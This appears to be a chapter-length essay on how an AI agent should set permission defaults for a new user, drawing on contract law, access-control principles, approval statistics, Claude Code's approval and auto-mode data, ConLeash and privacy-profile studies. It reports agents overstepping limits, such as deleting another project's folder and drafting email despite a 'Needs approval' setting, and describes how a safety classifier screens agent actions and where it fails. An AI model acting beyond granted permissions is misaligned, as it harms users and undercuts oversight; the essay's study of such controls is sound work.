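The designer has to decide what the assistant may do when the principal has not said what she permits. The same choice arises in contract law when an agreement leaves something out. A majoritarian default fills the gap with what most parties would have wanted, so few need to write their own term.

In a 1989 article, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes set a default term that the parties don't want, to make them state what they do want. They called this a penalty default, and others call it an information-forcing default. In their example, from sales law, a court can supply a reasonable price if a contract leaves it out, but generally won't enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity. Hardly anyone wants a contract for no goods, but the parties can state a quantity much more easily than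 a court can work one out later.

At a 2006 symposium that included *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules*, Eric Posner argued that contract law has no such rules, and Ayres replied that it does. A software designer can use the idea even if Posner is right.

Suppose 80 of every 100 principals would let the assistant share their calendars with hotels, and 20 wouldn't. Answering a question or changing a setting counts as 1 unit of harm, and an unwanted disclosure counts as 20. Under a majoritarian default, sharing starts switched on, and if all 20 objectors switch it off, the total harm is 20 units. Under an information-forcing default, sharing starts switched off and the assistant asks all 100 principals, so the total is 100 units.

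The majoritarian default is better here only if nearly all the objectors find the setting. If ten of them miss it, they lose 20 each and the other ten lose 1 each by changing it, for a total loss of 210. The total is 96 if four miss it, but 115 if five do, which is more than the loss from asking everybody.

Sharing by default also puts the burden on the woman to object to disclosures she may never have imagined. If sharing is off by default, the assistant has to tell her what it plans to send, and to whom, before sending it. That seems fairer, because the company behind the assistant knows much more than she does about what the software might do.

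Majoritarian defaults also have a justification that doesn't depend on efficiency. Stone (2026) argues in *Democratic Defaults* that they can give the parties a neutral starting point for working out how to fill a gap themselves. A setting based on most people's answers could serve that purpose if the woman can see it and easily change it, but a hidden one gives her nothing to discuss.

An information-forcing default has its own weakness, which is that habituation may lead her to give an answer that contains no information.

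## Refusing by default at the start, and when to stop

During a default-deny period, the agent takes no action in a given class without explicit approval. This requires no records from other people, so it works for the first customer of a new product and for kinds of action that nobody has yet approved or refused. Deciding when to end the period is harder. People approve so many requests without reading them that the agent can need a very large number of approvals from the principal before ending it.

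### Starting from no access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists eight principles for software that controls who may use what on a shared computer. One of them, which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults". Nobody has access to anything at first, and the software specifies when to grant it. The alternative is to allow everything and list the exceptions.

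"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues that the designer of a large system will fail to think properly about some of what it contains, so denying access by default is safer. An agent's designer has the same problem. For example, a list of forbidden actions written last year would not have included enrolling a traveller's face with an airline that didn't yet offer the service.

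Their other argument is about mistakes in the software. A faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse somebody who should have it, and that person soon complains, whereas a faulty rule for excluding people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. An agent's wrongful refusals get noticed this way only when the principal is waiting for the action. If the agent doesn't pay the hotel deposit, she will find out when she has no room. But if it never claims a refund she didn't know about, she won't complain, so losses from a default-deny period can go unnoticed.

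Two more of the principles affect how the period should end. "Complete mediation" means checking every access. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because someone's authority may have changed since. An agent that stops asking after enough approvals relies on earlier results in this way. "Psychological acceptability" means that people should be able to use the protection correctly and routinely, which they are unlikely to do if it asks them 40 questions on the first day. A designer can't fully satisfy both principles here, but Saltzer and Schroeder treat their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

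### Refusing, asking and waiting

During a default-deny period, the agent can ask the principal and do nothing until she answers, rather than refuse outright. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this kind of requirement a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. Refusing without asking her is stricter and makes sense mainly where her answer would be unreliable.

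Banks and payment companies in Singapore refuse some high-risk requests for a fixed time. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023) describes a 12-hour period after a customer activates a digital security token, during which the bank blocks high-risk activities such as adding a new payee or raising a transaction limit. Morgan Lewis' *MAS Issues Circular on Anti-Scam Measures for Major Payment Institutions* (2024) describes a similar wait of at least 12 hours after somebody logs in to an e-wallet on a new device. The delay gives the real customer time to notice, whereas asking for confirmation wouldn't help much because the person holding the new device may be the thief.

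Time alone doesn't help an agent as it helps a bank. A customer may well report a theft within 12 hours, which tells the bank that it isn't dealing with her. But an agent needs to know what its principal would allow, and it learns nothing about that from 12 hours in which she answers no requests. If she books one trip on Monday and doesn't use the assistant again for a month, a 30-day default-deny period will end with only one morning's answers on record. A wait is more useful if the agent tells her what it intends to do when the wait is over. For example, an assistant that lists in the evening the documents it will send the next morning gives her a night to object.

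Singapore's banks have also introduced a wait that doesn't depend on newness. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers* (2025), since 15 October 2025 the major retail banks may hold some transactions for 24 hours, or reject them, when they detect that a possible scam is quickly emptying an account. An agent whose default-deny period has ended could similarly go back to asking when its tasks suddenly change, for instance when payments rise from a few hundred euros to several thousand.

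### Counting approvals

Ending the period after a number of approvals at least ties it to evidence about the principal. Suppose she would refuse a share r of the requests in some class, and each answer is independent of the others. The chance that she approves n requests in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The designer chooses the highest refusal rate that would be tolerable, r₀, and sets n so that somebody who refuses that often would get through at most 5 per cent of the time:

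(1 − r₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r₀)

After 299 approvals in a row, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the person would refuse fewer than 1 per cent of such requests. For the same confidence that the person would refuse fewer than 5 per cent, 59 approvals in a row are enough.

| Refusal rate to rule out | Approvals needed with no refusals | Requests needed if the designer allows for one refusal |
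|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

The designer has to choose the column in advance. It is better to use a principal's whole record than her latest streak. If the test is 59 approvals in a row, and the count restarts after each refusal, everyone passes eventually. A principal who refuses 5 per cent of requests will pass after about 390 requests on average, with some 20 refusals in her record by then.

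Which row applies depends on the highest chance of refusal at which the agent may act without asking. With the figures used earlier for the conference trip, that limit was 5 per cent for paying a hotel deposit and 0.5 per cent for sending a passport scan. Someone who sends a passport scan six times a year would need about 100 years to give the required 598 approvals, but if the agent reads her calendar ten times a day, it will have 59 approvals in six days. A rule based on counting therefore lets the agent stop asking about things it does constantly, but not about rare and serious ones. That is mostly a good result, since a question about her passport every two months isn't much of a burden.

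Asking 59 questions is less reasonable for the deposits, because it is as bad for her as about three unapproved deposits. If she would always have said yes, all 59 questions were unnecessary.

Other people's records can greatly shorten the period. In the earlier example, 90 of every 100 principals always approve a request and the other ten approve it half the time. After four approvals in a row, the chance that a new principal would refuse the next request is 0.3 per cent, which is low enough even for the passport scan. The agent needs four approvals instead of 598, but only because it assumes that no principal's approval rate lies between those of the two groups. A principal who refuses one request in 50 would approve all four requests 92 per cent of the time, and the agent would then treat her as someone who never refuses.

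### What independence assumes

The formula assumes that each approval is a new and separate piece of evidence, drawn from the same kinds of request that the agent will later handle alone. Real approvals come in bunches. A woman who approves ten payments for one conference has mainly made a decision about the conference. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for answers that come in groups:

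effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of answers in each group, and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose she has approved 60 payments, ten for each of six trips, and ρ is 0.5. These count as about 11 separate approvals. The designer can therefore rule out only refusal rates above about 24 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if all 60 approvals were separate.

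The first requests are also likely to differ from later ones, since many people will probably try a new assistant on small errands before large ones. If her first 59 payments were all below 200 euros, they are weak evidence of whether she would approve a payment of 2,000. The distance test for established principals would still make the agent ask about the larger payment.

It also helps to count approvals separately for each class of action, so that approvals of calendar requests don't count towards letting the agent make payments without asking. But ten classes with 59 approvals each require 590 questions, and having more classes makes a mistake more likely. If she would refuse 5 per cent of requests in each class, and her answers in different classes are unrelated, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the ten classes will still pass the test.

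All of this assumes that she considered each request before approving it.

### How often people notice a bad request

The most detailed figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before doing either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. The company's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 per cent.

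A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading the requests, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users seem to look at plans more closely, though they may reject a plan for poor engineering rather than over permission.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen was different. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked it. The rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early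 in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with habituation, but may not be entirely due to it, because people who click through requests quickly also tend to reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The 17 per cent means that about five testers in six approved the dangerous command even before the session had worn them down. Other software may already have habituated them, or they may have read the command without recognising the danger. Recognising a harmful shell command takes some skill, whereas most people would understand a request to send their passport to a hotel.

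The results also call for caution because none of the testers was working on a project of their own. They had nothing to lose, so they were probably less careful than usual, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The findings on prompts are plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in them because it wanted to remove the prompts. In the article, it announces that Claude Code will stop asking for most approvals, and it promotes the change partly on the ground that users who adopt it get more work done.

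### What one approval is worth

These figures make it possible to estimate how much an agent learns from a yes. Suppose people approve acceptable commands 99 per cent of the time, which is an assumption, and unacceptable ones 86.4 per cent of the time, as the testers did. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the command was really acceptable to the person by

0.99 / 0.864 = 1.15

A refusal multiplies the odds that the command was acceptable by 0.01/0.136, which divides them by about 14. If the agent was 90 per cent sure that the command was acceptable, an approval raises that to 91 per cent and a refusal lowers it to 40 per cent.

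| | Share of dangerous commands blocked | Effect of an approval on the odds | Effect of a refusal on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | × 1.19 | ÷ 17 |
| Whole study | 13.6% | × 1.15 | ÷ 14 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | × 1.04 | ÷ 5 |

At the average rate, one refusal outweighs about 19 approvals. An agent that just counts approvals and refusals, as the beta formula does, gives the approvals far too much weight. Even a new principal's first approvals are weak evidence, and later ones in a long session are weaker.

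The release rule requires many more approvals when the principal overlooks requests she would object to. Suppose she would object to 1 per cent of requests if she thought about them, but catches only 13.6 per cent of those. The agent then sees her refuse about one request in 740. Ruling out a refusal rate that low takes about 2,200 approvals in a row instead of 299. If she catches only 5 per cent, it takes about 6,000.

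Hardly anyone would pass such a test. If people mistakenly refuse one acceptable request in 100, someone who objects to nothing has only a 5 per cent chance of approving 299 in a row, and practically no chance of approving 2,200. Lengthening the period also tires the person more, so their answers become less reliable. Collecting more answers can't make up for careless ones, so a designer would do better to ask fewer questions that each get some thought.

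### Users who end the period themselves

Many people don't wait for a release rule before letting an agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. The default at the time was to ask before each action, but users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

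Anthropic interprets the rise as trust that builds gradually, but notes that some users may just be setting the product up the way they prefer. People who last 750 sessions may also have been more relaxed from the start. Experienced users still paid some attention, interrupting Claude in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops). Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That can work well for code, where a developer can undo most edits, but it would help little once an agent had sent someone a passport scan.

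People's saved settings look less like considered trust. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. For 5 per cent it covered any command, and another 43 per cent had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. An agent that asks too often during a default-deny period can therefore end up with more freedom than the principal would have given it if it had asked less.

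### Claude Code's new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began to replace the questions with an automatic check called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. Enterprise customers and API users still had to turn auto mode on, though Anthropic planned to change that. In October, it said most of its other Claude apps would make the same change on those three plans.

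Under auto mode, Claude Code can read and search files, and edit those inside the current project, without further checks. A separate language model, used as a classifier, decides whether to allow most other actions. It is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier's quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

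Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval of each action. The classifier never approves some kinds of action, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

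Auto mode thus refuses only a small group of actions by default. It needs no approval history, so it works as well on a principal's first day as it does later.

The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent, of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they stopped only six that the classifier let through. Both missed the other 110. The classifier did less well in earlier tests, where it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. It also blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a separate sample of 10,000. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something else as consent. Anthropic says that "one approval isn't a pattern", but in some of these cases the classifier had relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action.

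Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A language model graded the sessions, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the difference doesn't show that auto mode caused the lower rate.

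These comparisons are all with a typical person who clicks through the questions. In its earlier account, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's first announcement of the feature, also warns that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intention is unclear or when it has too little information about the user's environment. Both conditions are likely with a new principal.

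The classifier is also much better suited to catching dangerous actions than to predicting what a particular person would object to. Deleting a company's database is bad for nearly everyone, but people disagree about letting an agent send their passport scan. The classifier's standard rules block sending data to a service the user never specified, so it might well stop the conference assistant from sending the scan to an unfamiliar booking site. But if the woman had named the site herself, the classifier would have little evidence of whether she would object.

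### What other permission systems offer

Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents before the change in Claude Code. They also reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They looked for systems that demand little effort from users, state permissions with formal precision, and enforce them by fixed rules instead of a language model's judgment. Each of these features appeared in 11 or 12 of the systems, but no system fully achieved all three.

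Only six clearly allowed a user to change or withdraw a permission after giving it, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. If approvals are weak evidence, an agent will sometimes end its default-deny period too soon. The principal then needs a way to make it ask again, which isn't possible in a system where permissions can't be withdrawn.

Commercial agents did better at letting people change their minds, but not always. Michael and Roesner found that once they had given Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, permission to read or delete files in a folder, they couldn't withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened sessions still had it. In the Claude chatbot, they set email to "Needs approval", but it still created a draft without asking. According to its reply, it had inferred permission from their request. The only way they found to stop this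 was to block the tool. OpenAI's Codex had a similar automatic reviewer, but it was off until the user turned it on, and it could only be turned on for every tool in the session at once.

### Permissions with a boundary

Most agents let a user answer a permission request with "allow once", which means she will be asked again next time, or "always allow", which can permit far more than she intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConLeash, a system that offers choices in between. ConLeash sits between an agent and the tools it uses through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

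ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. An earlier permission covers a new action only if the permission is at least as broad in all four respects. If the user has let the agent read files in one folder, the agent can read another file there without asking, but it has to ask before deleting that file or reading one from elsewhere. When two permissions apply, the more specific one takes precedence, and if equally specific ones conflict, ConLeash asks the user.

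ConLeash begins with a default-deny period, in which it asks the user about every action because it has no permissions on record. The period ends at different times for different actions, depending on the permissions she grants. Each question offers several ranges, such as this file, everything in its folder, or the whole project, and the range she picks becomes a rule. She therefore decides how much the agent may do without asking, and doesn't have to wait for it to infer this from a count of her approvals. The agent then relies on permission she has given rather than a prediction that she would give it. She can also add prohibitions in ordinary language, such as never sending files from outside the project to outsiders, and no later permission can override them.

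Li and colleagues tested this with 16 people. Each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary interface, where "always allow" covered everything a tool could do. Participants chose an "always allow" option in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with the ordinary interface. ConLeash let 41.9 per cent of tool calls go ahead without a question because an existing permission covered them. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

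The difference suggests that people are reluctant to give standing permission largely because it is usually so broad. That may also help explain why so many of Wu and colleagues' participants said yes but wanted the assistant to ask next time. But only three of the 16 people who used ConLeash had said beforehand that they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" to make prompts go away. Some of them were probably doing the same with ConLeash. A careless click there still does less damage, because it grants a narrower permission. The ConLeash study was too small and short to show whether people would keep choosing thoughtfully once they were used to the new prompts.

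The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had already allowed. ConLeash caught 278 of these, and Claude Code's auto mode caught six. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary operation on local files. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its own definition of a boundary to decide which calls crossed one. They also acknowledge that auto mode was designed for a different problem.

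A user may still approve an action that goes beyond an earlier permission. ConLeash would have intervened in about one call in five, or between five and six times a session. If users approved 97 per cent of these 278 requests, as they do in Claude Code, they would refuse about eight. So scoped permissions reduce the number of requests, but enough may remain for people to start approving them without reading them.

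ConLeash also relies on a language model to describe each action before it applies its fixed rules, and a wrong description can make it ask a needless question or skip a necessary one. Its rules can't yet include a time limit such as "allow for today". This matters for the woman with the conference trip, who may be happy for the assistant to pay hotels and share her calendar until she gets home, but want it to ask again after that.

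## Asking a few questions at the outset

During a default-deny period, the agent learns what the principal allows only as requests arrive. Onboarding questions let it learn some of this before any action is pending. A few answers can't cover hundreds of possible requests, so designers usually combine them with other people's records. If the woman with the conference trip answers five questions the same way a group of earlier users did, the agent can use that group's other answers to estimate the rest of hers.

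### Turning other people's settings into a questionnaire

The designer first sorts earlier users into privacy profiles, groups of people who made similar choices about permissions. A program then builds a decision tree, a branching questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. The new principal answers questions until she reaches the end of a branch, which assigns her to a profile. The agent then recommends the settings that people with that profile tended to choose. The principal's own answers about permissions determine her group, whereas a fraud-scoring system uses a customer's first transactions to find her peer group.

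Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the method for Android phones, where apps may request access to the owner's location, contacts, camera and so on. In *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, a draft of their main paper, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) form the profiles by first representing each user's choices as a table. The table has a cell for each combination of app category, type of data and purpose, such as games that use location for advertising. A cell contains −1 if the user denied all such requests and 1 if she allowed them all. Nobody has apps of every kind, so a statistical procedure estimates the empty cells from patterns in the filled ones. A clustering program then groups users with similar tables, and the researchers choose the number of groups that best predicts settings they had set aside for testing.

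### Choosing the next question

Suppose the conference assistant has 100 earlier users in three profiles. Fifty relaxed users let it do everything a trip might need. Thirty careful users let it share their calendars with the companies they book with, but not their identity documents. Twenty wary users let it share neither. All 100 let it pay small deposits.

The program measures its uncertainty about a new principal's profile with entropy:

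H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that she has profile i. Entropy is zero when her profile is certain and highest when all profiles are equally likely. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, weighted by how likely each answer is.

| Question | If she says yes | If she says no | Average entropy afterwards | Information gain |
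|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I pay small deposits? | Any profile (1.49 bits) | Nobody says no | 1.49 | 0 |
| May I share your calendar with companies you book with? | Relaxed or careful (0.95 bits) | Wary (0 bits) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| May I send them your identity documents? | Relaxed (0 bits) | Careful or wary (0.97 bits) | 0.49 | 1.00 |

The assistant therefore asks a new principal about identity documents first. If she says yes, it knows her profile and can stop. If she says no, it asks about the calendar. New principals answer 1.5 questions on average in this order, compared with 1.8 if the assistant starts with the calendar.

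Real people with the same profile don't all give the same answers. If one person in ten in each profile gave the opposite answer about identity documents, the gain from that question would fall to 0.53 bits, and the assistant should ask about the calendar first.

Information gain, like any rule that only reduces uncertainty, does not account for how much an answer matters. If careful and wary users differed over music listening history instead of the calendar, a question about music would have the same gain of 0.72 bits, although much less depends on the answer. The value-of-information rule does account for this difference.

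### The Carnegie Mellon studies

The first large study, *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones* (Liu, Lin and Sadeh, 2013), used settings that 4.8 million people had chosen on their own phones. These people, mainly in mainland China, used an app called LBE Privacy Guard. For each of 12 kinds of access, they could allow an app, deny it, or have the phone ask every time.

Many users had never changed a setting, so the researchers could learn little from their records about what they wanted. They kept only people who had at least 20 apps and had chosen "deny" or "ask" at least once, which left 239,402, or 5 per cent. Even among the 100 most popular apps, at least four-fifths of these users made the same choice for only 63.9 per cent of app-permission pairs. The researchers concluded that no single set of defaults would suit everyone, but that a small number of profiles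 could probably capture most people's preferences. They left out everyone who was content to allow everything, so the profiles probably describe a more cautious group than the general public.

In *Personalized Privacy Assistants for Mobile and IoT*, Das, Degeling and Sadeh (2017) used the same data to estimate that the accuracy of the predicted settings would rise from 87.8 to 91.8 per cent if each user answered about six more questions, and to 94 per cent with about 12 more. Each user had about 60 settings, so the first six questions would prevent about 2.4 wrong settings and the next six about 1.3. The first six are worth asking if a wrong setting is at least 2.5 times as bad as a question, and the next six only if it is at least about 4.5 times as bad.

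For the privacy assistant, the researchers collected new settings in a field study of 84 Android users. In the second week, participants received a daily "nudge", a message about how often their apps had used a certain kind of data and sometimes why. The researchers wanted the nudges to make people think about their settings, so that the profiles would reflect choices people had considered and not defaults they had ignored.

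The clustering program found seven profiles, but one permissive profile contained 67 of the 84 people and the most restrictive contained two. A new user who matched the most restrictive profile would get recommendations based largely on data from two people. The participants were also unusual, since 78 were men, their median age was 23, and all had modified their phones to get more control over the software.

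New users answered at most five yes-or-no questions. Each question concerned a type of data in general, its use by one category of app, or its use for one purpose, such as location for advertising. The assistant asked only about cases that arose with the apps on the user's phone, and it listed those apps beside the question. It then recommended permissions to deny, and the user could accept the list, change individual items or reject it.

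*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) reports a field test with 72 people on their own phones. Of these, 49 had the assistant and 23 did not, according to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016), the university's account of the test. Users adopted 78.7 per cent of the assistant's recommendations. Everyone then received daily nudges for six days, during which users of the assistant reversed only 5.1 per cent of the settings they had adopted.

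The low reversal rate suggests that people hadn't accepted the recommendations carelessly, but the study's design weakens this evidence. The assistant recommended only denials, and a message about surprising data use is more likely to make someone deny another permission than restore one. Six days may also be too short to discover that a denial has broken something. Of the nine people in the draft's smaller sample who rejected at least one recommendation, seven said it would have restricted an app's features, and four said it didn't match their preferences.

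If the assistant had applied its recommendations without showing them, about one in five would have gone against the user's wishes. A wrong denial usually just stops a feature from working. But an agent that granted itself permissions with the same accuracy would sometimes do things the user would not have approved. Going ahead would be better than asking only if a mistake was less than about 4.7 times as bad as interrupting the user with a question.

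The assistant avoided this by letting the user review the whole list on one screen. Once she accepts an item, it is her decision and no longer a guess about her. Spice writes that a privacy assistant may eventually be trustworthy enough to make many of these decisions automatically, but it would then be acting on predictions about her instead of her consent.

### Preferences in the principal's own words

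A language model can also work from a free-text description of what the principal wants, without profiles or a database of earlier users. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested this with 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain. Each wrote a privacy statement by answering four open questions about how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they weighed privacy against convenience, which information they considered sensitive, and what made them trust others. Writing the statement typically took about eight minutes.

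Participants then decided whether well-known apps should have access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Some requests named only the app and the data, while others described a situation, such as pressing a button to call a driver. The researchers collected 14,682 decisions and had language models decide the same requests, with and without the participant's statement.

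Without any statement, six models agreed with the majority of participants on 75 to 86 per cent of the requests. A designer with no approval records could therefore use a language model as a rough population prior. But the majority is often a poor guide to one person. Where a request named only the app and the data, more than three-quarters of participants agreed with one another in just 38 of 84 cases. The researchers gave the statements to two of the models, with these results:

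| | GPT-4o, no statement | GPT-4o, with statement | Mistral, no statement | Mistral, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the participant's | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Lowest match with any one participant | 38% | 22% | 27% | 17% |
| Highest match with any one participant | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Model allowed what the participant denied | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
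| Model denied what the participant allowed | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

The statements improved the average only slightly, because large gains for some people offset losses for others. Individual changes ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. People with extreme views benefited most, since "allow everything" is easy to write and follow. Longer statements helped a little, but length explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how well GPT-4o matched people.

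The statements also didn't fully override the models' own tendencies. On 31 of the requests that named only the app and the data, more than two-thirds of participants said no. Without a statement, GPT-4o would have allowed three of these. Even with the statements, it denied those three only 35 per cent of the time on average, compared with 91 per cent for the other 28. A designer can't assume that a principal's description will correct a model's existing assumptions about people in general.

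These results fall well short of what an agent needs to act without asking. Participants denied about 55 per cent of all requests, so GPT-4o with the statements allowed about 19 per cent of the requests they refused. When it allowed a request, the participant had agreed only about 71 per cent of the time. At that rate, acting is better than asking only if a mistake is less than 3.4 times as bad as a question, which rules out acting without asking on the hotel deposit and the passport scan.

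Groschupp and colleagues describe a setting that leaves uncertain cases to the user. GPT-4o allowed a request only with complete confidence but could deny one with 50 per cent. It decided 64 per cent of requests and never allowed anything the participant had denied, but three in ten of its decisions denied something the participant had allowed. The model had denied about 64 per cent of all requests to begin with, so nearly all its decisions in this setting must have been denials. An agent with these thresholds would still have to ask before almost everything it did.

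### Agreeing with the model afterwards

Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases, the participant and the model had disagreed about whether to allow the request. After reading the reasons, participants preferred the model's choice in 49 per cent of these cases, kept their own in 42 per cent, and were unsure in the rest.

Participants were much more likely to accept the model's view when it was the more cautious one. When participants had allowed a request that the model denied, about 60 per cent came to agree with the model. When they had denied a request that the model allowed, only 27 per cent did, and 64 per cent still disagreed. An agent therefore has some reason to be more cautious than a principal's first answer, but very little reason to be less cautious. If it overrode her refusals because it expected her to agree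 on reflection, it would usually be wrong.

Participants had just read an argument for the model's choice and none for their own, so some may have changed their minds for a bad reason. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of good decisions from that of persuasive explanations. Their estimate that GPT-4o decided correctly in 79 to 99 per cent of cases depends partly on counting these changes of mind in its favour. For requests with a clear right answer, they also scored GPT-4o against their own judgment of which access an app needed.

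Participants allowed 45 per cent of the requests that the researchers had classed as unnecessary or unrelated to the app's purpose, while GPT-4o with the statements denied 87 per cent of them. An assistant could flag such requests without overriding anyone. For instance, it could tell the woman that a booking site doesn't need her passport scan and then let her decide whether to send it.

### When a language model writes the questions

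A decision tree can use only questions its designer has prepared, and it needs enough earlier answers to calculate information gain. A language model can write a new question for each person without any approval records. But in the tests by Dong and colleagues, Gemini probably overestimated the value of the answers, and the same error at sign-up would lead to a long questionnaire.

A conversation isn't necessarily better than a form. Groschupp and colleagues randomly assigned participants to either a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions or a fixed form. On average, GPT-4o matched both groups' decisions about equally well. Asking about phones rather than privacy in general also made no overall difference. A chatbot that chose each question for its effect on later decisions might do better.

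A designer could also have the language model suggest questions suited to the principal's first tasks and let ordinary code choose among them, though the code would still need some records from earlier users.

### When words and conduct differ

People don't always act as they say they will. Groschupp and colleagues read the statements of the ten people whom personalisation had helped most and the ten it had harmed most. Those it helped had usually written a definite statement, such as that they grant every permission an app requests, and then decided accordingly. Some of those it harmed had written strict statements but then granted permissions freely, or the reverse. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little guidance.

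Participants with Android phones could also report which permissions they had granted. In 77 per cent of these cases, they had allowed the same access in the study, but for the camera the figure was only 64 per cent. Part of this mismatch may come from the phone settings rather than the answers, because a permission can stay on for years after the phone's owner has forgotten about it. Most of the LBE users' settings had the same weakness, and habituation also leads people to approve requests without considering them. People's actions, like their statements, are therefore an imperfect measure of what they want.

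An agent with a new user knows only what she has told it, and has to decide what to do when her later decisions differ from that. Suppose she says at sign-up that hotels may not see her calendar without her permission, and then approves five such requests in a week. Each approval covers only that disclosure and doesn't cancel her instruction, especially if she was clicking quickly, so the agent should keep asking, or ask whether she wants to change the rule. If she had instead said that hotels may see her calendar and then refused a request, the agent should follow the refusal, which is more recent and more specific, and ask next time.

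It isn't safe to leave a language model to reconcile a person's statement with their decisions. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of each participant's decisions along with the statement, its agreement with the participant's other decisions fell by about one percentage point. It denied more requests, which prevented some unwanted access but blocked slightly more access that people wanted.

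### How far an answer reaches

Of the four substitutes for an approval history, only a default-deny period and onboarding questions produce answers from the principal herself. Her answer to an onboarding question can therefore be real consent, but only to what she understood the question to cover.

People seem to fill in the missing details of a general question charitably. Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, asked 994 Android users in the United States whether various apps could access their calendar, contacts and location, first without giving a purpose and then for three purposes: the app's own functions, advertising, and unspecified uses. The answers without a purpose didn't differ significantly from those for the app's own functions, but differed clearly from those for the other two. The researchers suggest as one explanation that participants had assumed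 the app needed the data to work.

If the woman says yes to "May I share your calendar?", she probably means that the assistant may share it when her task requires it. A clearer question would specify the data, the recipient and the purpose, such as "May I send your passport scan to airlines and hotels when they need it to complete a booking you asked for?" A yes to this covers sending the scan to the hotel she has chosen, but not to a price-comparison site or a hotel that wants to keep it for future visits.

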